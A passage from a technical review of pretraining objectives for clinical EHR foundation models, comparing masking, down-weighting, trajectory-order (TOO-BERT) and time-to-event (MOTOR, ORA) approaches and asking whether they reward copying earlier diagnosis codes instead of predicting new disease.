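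Down-weighting appears to have had no consistent effect on new diagnoses in EHRSHOT, and these results are not strong evidence against it either. For hypertension, the version without down-weighting scored only 0.003 higher than the λ = 0.5 version. Lupus and celiac disease had about 20 positive cases each, so their scores are very uncertain. The researchers could use only about a quarter of the rows in EHRSHOT, partly because the two health systems use different codes.

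### Choosing an approach

The right choice depends mainly on whether the finished model should predict recurring codes at all.

| Purpose of the model | Where to start | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Finding codes missing from a list of current conditions | Token masking | A rule that copies the last visit |
| Forecasting everything at the next visit | Next-visit prediction with λ = 1 | The same copying rule |
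| Fine-tuning to predict a new disease | Global code masking, with related diagnoses hidden together | Token masking in the same network at the same rate |
| Forecasting many new diseases without fine-tuning | Next-visit prediction with λ = 0.5 | λ = 1, and the version that weights both outcomes |

A method that discourages repetition will make the model worse for the first two purposes. Global masking and down-weighting are reasonable to try for the last two, but it is not yet safe to assume that they help. Global masking is unlikely to make much difference if most patients have only one visit. Fine-tuning can also undo its effect if the labels include recurring disease.

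Down-weighting should probably apply to chronic diagnoses first, while laboratory results keep their full weight. For infections and injuries, one could count only recent occurrences.

The best criteria for choosing λ are AUROC and AUPRC on new onsets in the validation patients, not the on-time ratio. Each setting also needs several training runs, because the differences in RAVEN's results are about as large as the likely noise.

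Those runs can use a smaller model. At λ = 0.5, a 47-million-parameter version of RAVEN had a mean two-year AUROC of 0.775, close to the 0.780 of the 144-million-parameter main model. A team could compare settings by running the smaller model several times, then train the larger one only at λ = 1 and at the best alternative. If the two perform equally well on new disease, λ = 1 is the better choice because it leaves the probabilities of recurring codes unbiased.

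## Training on the order and timing of the whole trajectory

Masking and down-weighting change how much a model gains from repeated codes, but they don't train it on the order and timing of a patient's history. Two other kinds of objective are meant to do that. One trains the model to recognize when codes or visits are out of order, and the other trains it to predict how long it will be until each code next appears. Both have improved the prediction of new disease in some experiments, but it is unclear whether they did so by discouraging shortcuts.

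### How TOO-BERT learns order

TOO-BERT, whose name comes from "trajectory order objective", is a BERT-style model of diagnoses and drugs. Amirahmadi, Etminani and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-Ordered Objectives for Self-Supervised Representation Learning of Temporal Healthcare Data Using Transformers*, pretrained it as follows:

1. Give each code the number of its visit, so that all codes in a visit share a position.
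2. Apply token masking at a rate of 15%, as in BEHRT.
3. Make a false version of the trajectory by swapping some of its codes or visits.
4. Train the network to tell true trajectories from false ones.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses for the two tasks:

L = *w*_MLM L_MLM + *w*_TOO L_TOO

Here L_MLM is the loss on the masked codes, L_TOO is the loss on the true-or-false question, and the two *w*s are weights. The researchers trained on both tasks together because a network that learns them one after the other may forget the first.

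They tried four ways of choosing what to swap.

| Scheme | What changes places | Which pairs it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Random code swapping | Two codes from different visits | None |
| Conditional code swapping | Two codes from different visits | Codes that usually occur in one order |
| Random visit swapping | The full contents of two visits | None |
| Conditional visit swapping | The full contents of two visits | Visits that contain such codes |

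For the conditional schemes, the researchers took each pair of codes and counted how often each one appears at a later visit than the other. A pair scores highly if one order is much more common than the reverse. In MIMIC-IV, for example, chronic kidney disease often follows diabetes but rarely precedes it. The score for two visits is the sum of the scores for their codes, so visits with many codes probably score higher.

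### Detecting the swaps

The study applied the method to two very different datasets. The MIMIC-IV data covered about 173,000 patients, who averaged 2.5 visits and 61 codes each. The Malmö Diet and Cancer Cohort covered about 30,000 Swedish adults, who averaged 18 visits and 257 codes each, with a "visit" defined as a six-month window. The network was very small, with one transformer layer and about 300,000 parameters.

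| Scheme | MIMIC-IV | Malmö |
|---|---|---|
| Random code swapping | Easy to detect with over 40% of codes swapped | Not detected at any rate |
| Conditional code swapping | Easy to detect with over 40% of codes swapped | Detected only with over 45% swapped |
| Random visit swapping | Detected after a single swap | 80% accuracy with 40% of visits swapped |
| Conditional visit swapping | Hard to detect after a single swap | Detected only with over 80% swapped |

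In the Malmö data, the network detected random code swaps better when training started from the network already trained on conditional swaps. Accuracy reached 0.684 with 45% of codes swapped, though the paper also gives a figure of about 0.74. The network could therefore detect heavy disorder in long records, but it could not detect when only a few codes were misplaced.

### Scores on new disease

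The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict a first diagnosis of heart failure or Alzheimer's disease at the next visit, or a hospital stay of more than five days. For the two diseases, they cut off each record before the first diagnosis so that copying an old diagnosis could not help. For heart failure, they also removed the drugs that treat it. The table gives AUROC.

| Pretraining | Heart failure, Malmö | Alzheimer's, Malmö | Heart failure, MIMIC-IV | Long stay, MIMIC-IV |
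|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.862 | 0.602 |
| With random code swapping | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.881 | 0.584 |
| With conditional code swapping | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.898 | 0.604 |
| With random visit swapping | 0.728 | 0.704 | 0.879 | 0.573 |
| With conditional visit swapping | 0.739 | 0.719 | 0.872 | 0.588 |

Amirahmadi and colleagues conclude that TOO-BERT beats masking alone on every task, but they base this on the best of the four schemes for each task. Across all 16 comparisons, swapping improved predictions in nine and worsened them in seven. On the long Malmö records, code swapping made predictions worse and visit swapping made them better.

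The best gains for heart failure, 0.062 and 0.036, are larger than the spread between runs, but the runs repeated only the fine-tuning, so that spread leaves out variation from pretraining. Masking alone was also a weak baseline, since a simple feed-forward network without pretraining matched it on heart failure (0.679 and 0.860).

The study has no control for the effect of simply adding a second task. One could train the same network to detect codes inserted from another patient's record, a task that uses the same classifier but doesn't depend on order. If that raised the scores as much, order would not explain the gain.

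### What can give a swap away

A model may be able to detect swaps without learning how diseases progress.

Swapping codes within a visit would teach the model their listing order, which may come from billing. TOO-BERT avoids this by swapping codes only between visits. Codes in the same visit also share a position, so the transformer does not receive their listing order. Fine-tuning could expose that order to the model because it adds a GRU, which reads the codes one at a time.

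**Repeated codes.** Swapping two copies of the same code changes nothing, yet the model still has to call the result false. The invented patient's record allows 33 swaps of single codes between visits:

| Result of the swap | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes, because the codes are identical | 7 |
| A visit ends up with two copies of a code | 23 |
| The order changes without creating a duplicate | 3 |

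For example, if visit 2 already includes a diabetes code, swapping diabetes at visit 1 with heart failure at visit 2 leaves visit 2 with two diabetes codes. If real visits never contain duplicate codes, the model can detect most swaps by looking for duplicates.

The paper reports no test for either problem. The conditional scheme should rarely pick two identical codes, because swapping them doesn't change their order. Duplicates could still be frequent, since the Malmö patients averaged about 200 drug codes from a vocabulary of 111, so at least 44% of those codes were repeats. But the network failed to detect random code swaps in that dataset, which suggests that duplicates were not an easy clue there, perhaps because the six-month windows already contained repeated prescriptions.

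A model could learn that a kidney disease code rarely appears at a first visit and label any trajectory that starts with one as false. It would need only the code and the visit number, not any knowledge of what leads to kidney disease. Conditional swapping may encourage this shortcut by favoring codes that typically come late. The researchers did not test for this, so it remains a conjecture. One could check by fitting a logistic regression in which each code's contribution depends only on its visit number. If the regression detected swaps about as well as the transformer, the task would require little understanding of how diseases are related.

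A model can also detect when whole visits have been swapped by learning that chronic codes persist, which is the same pattern that makes copying work. For example, if the invented patient's visits 1 and 3 change places, heart failure appears at the first two visits and then disappears.

The paper's evidence that TOO-BERT learned more complex patterns is a set of attention maps for one patient. The model trained on masking alone attended mostly to the latest codes, while the others spread their attention more widely. Amirahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that a quantitative analysis would be better. The shuffling tests described earlier would more directly test whether the fine-tuned model relies on order.

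The order task makes more sense when the order reflects changes in the body rather than record-keeping. *SSL-AD* (2025) describes a similar task in which a model predicts whether a series of brain scans is in the right order.

### Predicting when each code will next appear

MOTOR, released in 2023, learns timing instead of order. Steinberg and colleagues trained it to predict, after each event in a record, the time until each of 8,192 codes next appears. Many of these codes do not appear before the record ends, which is called censoring. In those cases, the record shows only that the wait was longer than the time observed.

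MOTOR divides the future into 8 or 16 intervals and predicts a rate λ for each code in each interval. The likelihood for one code in one interval is

L = [λ exp(−λ*U*)]^δ × [exp(−λ*U*)]^(1 − δ)

where *U* is the time observed in that interval before the code appears or observation ends, and δ is 1 if the code appears in the interval and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose λ is 0.5 a year. If the code appears after two years, the likelihood is 0.5 × exp(−1), or 0.18. If the record ends after two years without the code, it is exp(−1), or 0.37.

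Steinberg and colleagues compared this objective with next-code prediction on the same data. They tested both on predicting the time to a first diagnosis after a randomly chosen visit, and removed the codes for the tested diseases from the pretraining targets. They scored both with the C statistic, which resembles AUROC but measures whether patients who fall ill sooner get higher predicted risks.

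| Disease | Next-code pretraining | Time-to-event pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Celiac disease | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Heart attack | 0.862 | 0.887 |
| Lupus | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| Stroke | 0.857 | 0.875 |

The gains are statistically significant for all but fatty liver disease and pancreatic cancer. This is good evidence that the objective helps predict new diagnoses. But the test had no gap after the prediction date, and half of the cases were diagnosed within 6 to 11 months, depending on the disease, so doctors may already have suspected some of them by the prediction date.

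### Whether timing removes the reward for copying

Suppose the invented patient's visits are a year apart and the record ends at visit 3. MOTOR's targets would be:

| Code | Wait after visit 1 | Wait after visit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 year | 1 year |
| Hypertension | 1 year | 1 year |
| Heart failure | 1 year | 1 year |
| Kidney disease | 2 years | 1 year |
| Pneumonia | More than 2 years | More than 1 year |

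The wait for diabetes is simply the time to the next visit. To predict it, a model needs to know that diabetes is already in the record and how often the patient comes in. If a patient makes *v* visits a year at random times, and a code has a chance *r* of appearing at each, the code's rate is

λ = *vr*

If a patient has two visits a year and a 90% chance of a diabetes code at each, λ is 1.8 a year. The objective therefore still rewards copying, but it also rewards predicting the interval between visits. The number of visits also affects the rate of every other code, including codes for new diseases, so a good estimate of *v* improves thousands of predictions.

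We can estimate how large the reward for copying is. If a model replaces an average rate λ₀ with a patient's true rate λ, its expected log-likelihood rises by

λ ln(λ/λ₀) − (λ − λ₀)

for each year observed before the code appears. Suppose the average rate of diabetes codes is 0.2 a year, and the model learns from an old code that this patient's rate is 1.8. With five years of record left, the expected gain is 1.31. If the model instead learns that a patient's rate of first kidney disease is 0.04 a year when the average is 0.02, the gain is only 0.035. With these invented but plausible rates, recognizing the old diabetes code is worth about 37 times as much.

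For the same reason, MOTOR's scores on its pretraining targets are weak evidence of how well it predicts new disease. The median C statistic over those targets was 0.842 on the hospital data, but the targets include codes that the patient already had.

A simple baseline would show how much of such a score comes from these two shortcuts. For each code, it would multiply the patient's past visit rate by the code's average frequency per visit, using separate averages for patients with and without the code in their history.

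The target is also the time to a code, which may be recorded well after the disease begins. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares diagnosis codes with blood tests taken when people enrolled in a study. Of those who received their first diabetes code in the following year, 48% already had blood sugar in the diabetic range at enrollment.

Misdated codes would also distort these targets. Steinberg and colleagues moved billing codes to the end of each visit before training. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment, EHR2Trace, in which a model trained on diagnoses dated too early scored well but lost accuracy on correctly dated histories.

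### Newer objectives

*One Loss to Rule Them All* (Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent comparison. Its objective, ORA, trains the model to predict both when each code will next appear and its value, such as a laboratory result. It divides time and value into bins and trains the model to put high probability on the correct combination.

To isolate the effect of the training objective, they trained three transformers with the same tokenizer and about 120 million parameters each. One predicted the next code, one predicted the time to each code, and one predicted both the time and the value. The table gives the C-index, a version of the C statistic, for the time to a first diagnosis after a hospital stay. The last column shows a separate next-token model that follows the design of Wornow and colleagues and uses a different tokenizer. Columbia is a large medical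 center in New York.

| Data and disease | Next code | Time | Time and value | Separate next-token model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, heart attack | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.833 | 0.810 |
| MIMIC-IV, fatty liver disease | 0.706 | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.688 |
| MIMIC-IV, stroke | 0.702 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.843 |
| Columbia, heart attack | 0.724 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.758 |
| Columbia, celiac disease | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.743 | 0.622 |
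| Columbia, stroke | 0.769 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.808 |
| Columbia, fatty liver disease | 0.637 | 0.664 | 0.692 | 0.704 |
| Mean | 0.700 | 0.769 | 0.781 | 0.748 |

Training on time beat training on the next code in all seven comparisons, which supports the earlier result for MOTOR. But the average gain of 0.069 probably overstates the benefit. The separate next-token model did much better than the one in the controlled comparison, and training on time beat it by only 0.021. The test also involves predicting the time to a diagnosis, which closely matches what the time-based models learned in pretraining.

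ORA's target is still the next appearance of each code, whether or not the patient has had it before. Jing and colleagues did not test whether their models copy earlier codes less, so the gain could come from better estimates of visit frequency, better modeling of disease, or both.

In *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients*, Flamholz, Tracy and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on the type and timing of events. They hid the last six events of each test patient's record and scored the model on predicting serious conditions that had not been diagnosed before. Average recall was only 10%. For chronic kidney disease, precision was 47% and recall was 18%. Guessing in proportion to how common each condition was gave 1% for both.

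These scores may not reflect how often the model copies earlier diagnoses. The researchers excluded patients who had one of the conditions both in their history and in the "future event predictions", which removed 40% of the test patients. If that phrase refers to the model's output, they excluded the patients for whom the model had repeated an old diagnosis. They also did not train a comparison model without timing, so the benefit of the objective is unknown.

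Another idea is to predict a summary of the patient's state instead of exact codes. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?*, trained a network to predict the internal vectors that a second network produces for hidden events, hoping to put less emphasis on routine and repeated entries. On MIMIC-IV, all three versions they tested predicted death and readmission less well than ordinary token masking. The version that predicted the next 24 hours came closest, with an AUROC of 0.757 for death in intensive care against 0.774 for masking. None of the tasks involved predicting new disease, where copying matters most, so the idea is still untested there.

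Leaving out repeats removes the reward for copying more directly. *TRAIL-UKB* does this by using data that contain only the first occurrence of each of 1,127 diagnoses. A time-to-event model could keep repeats in the input but leave any code the patient already has out of the loss. Unlike RAVEN's weighting, this would not bias the remaining predictions. Visit frequency would still help the model, but old diagnoses would count only as risk factors for new ones. To test whether this change improves forecasts of new disease, researchers could train MOTOR or ORA with and without it and score both versions on first diagnoses at least a year ahead.
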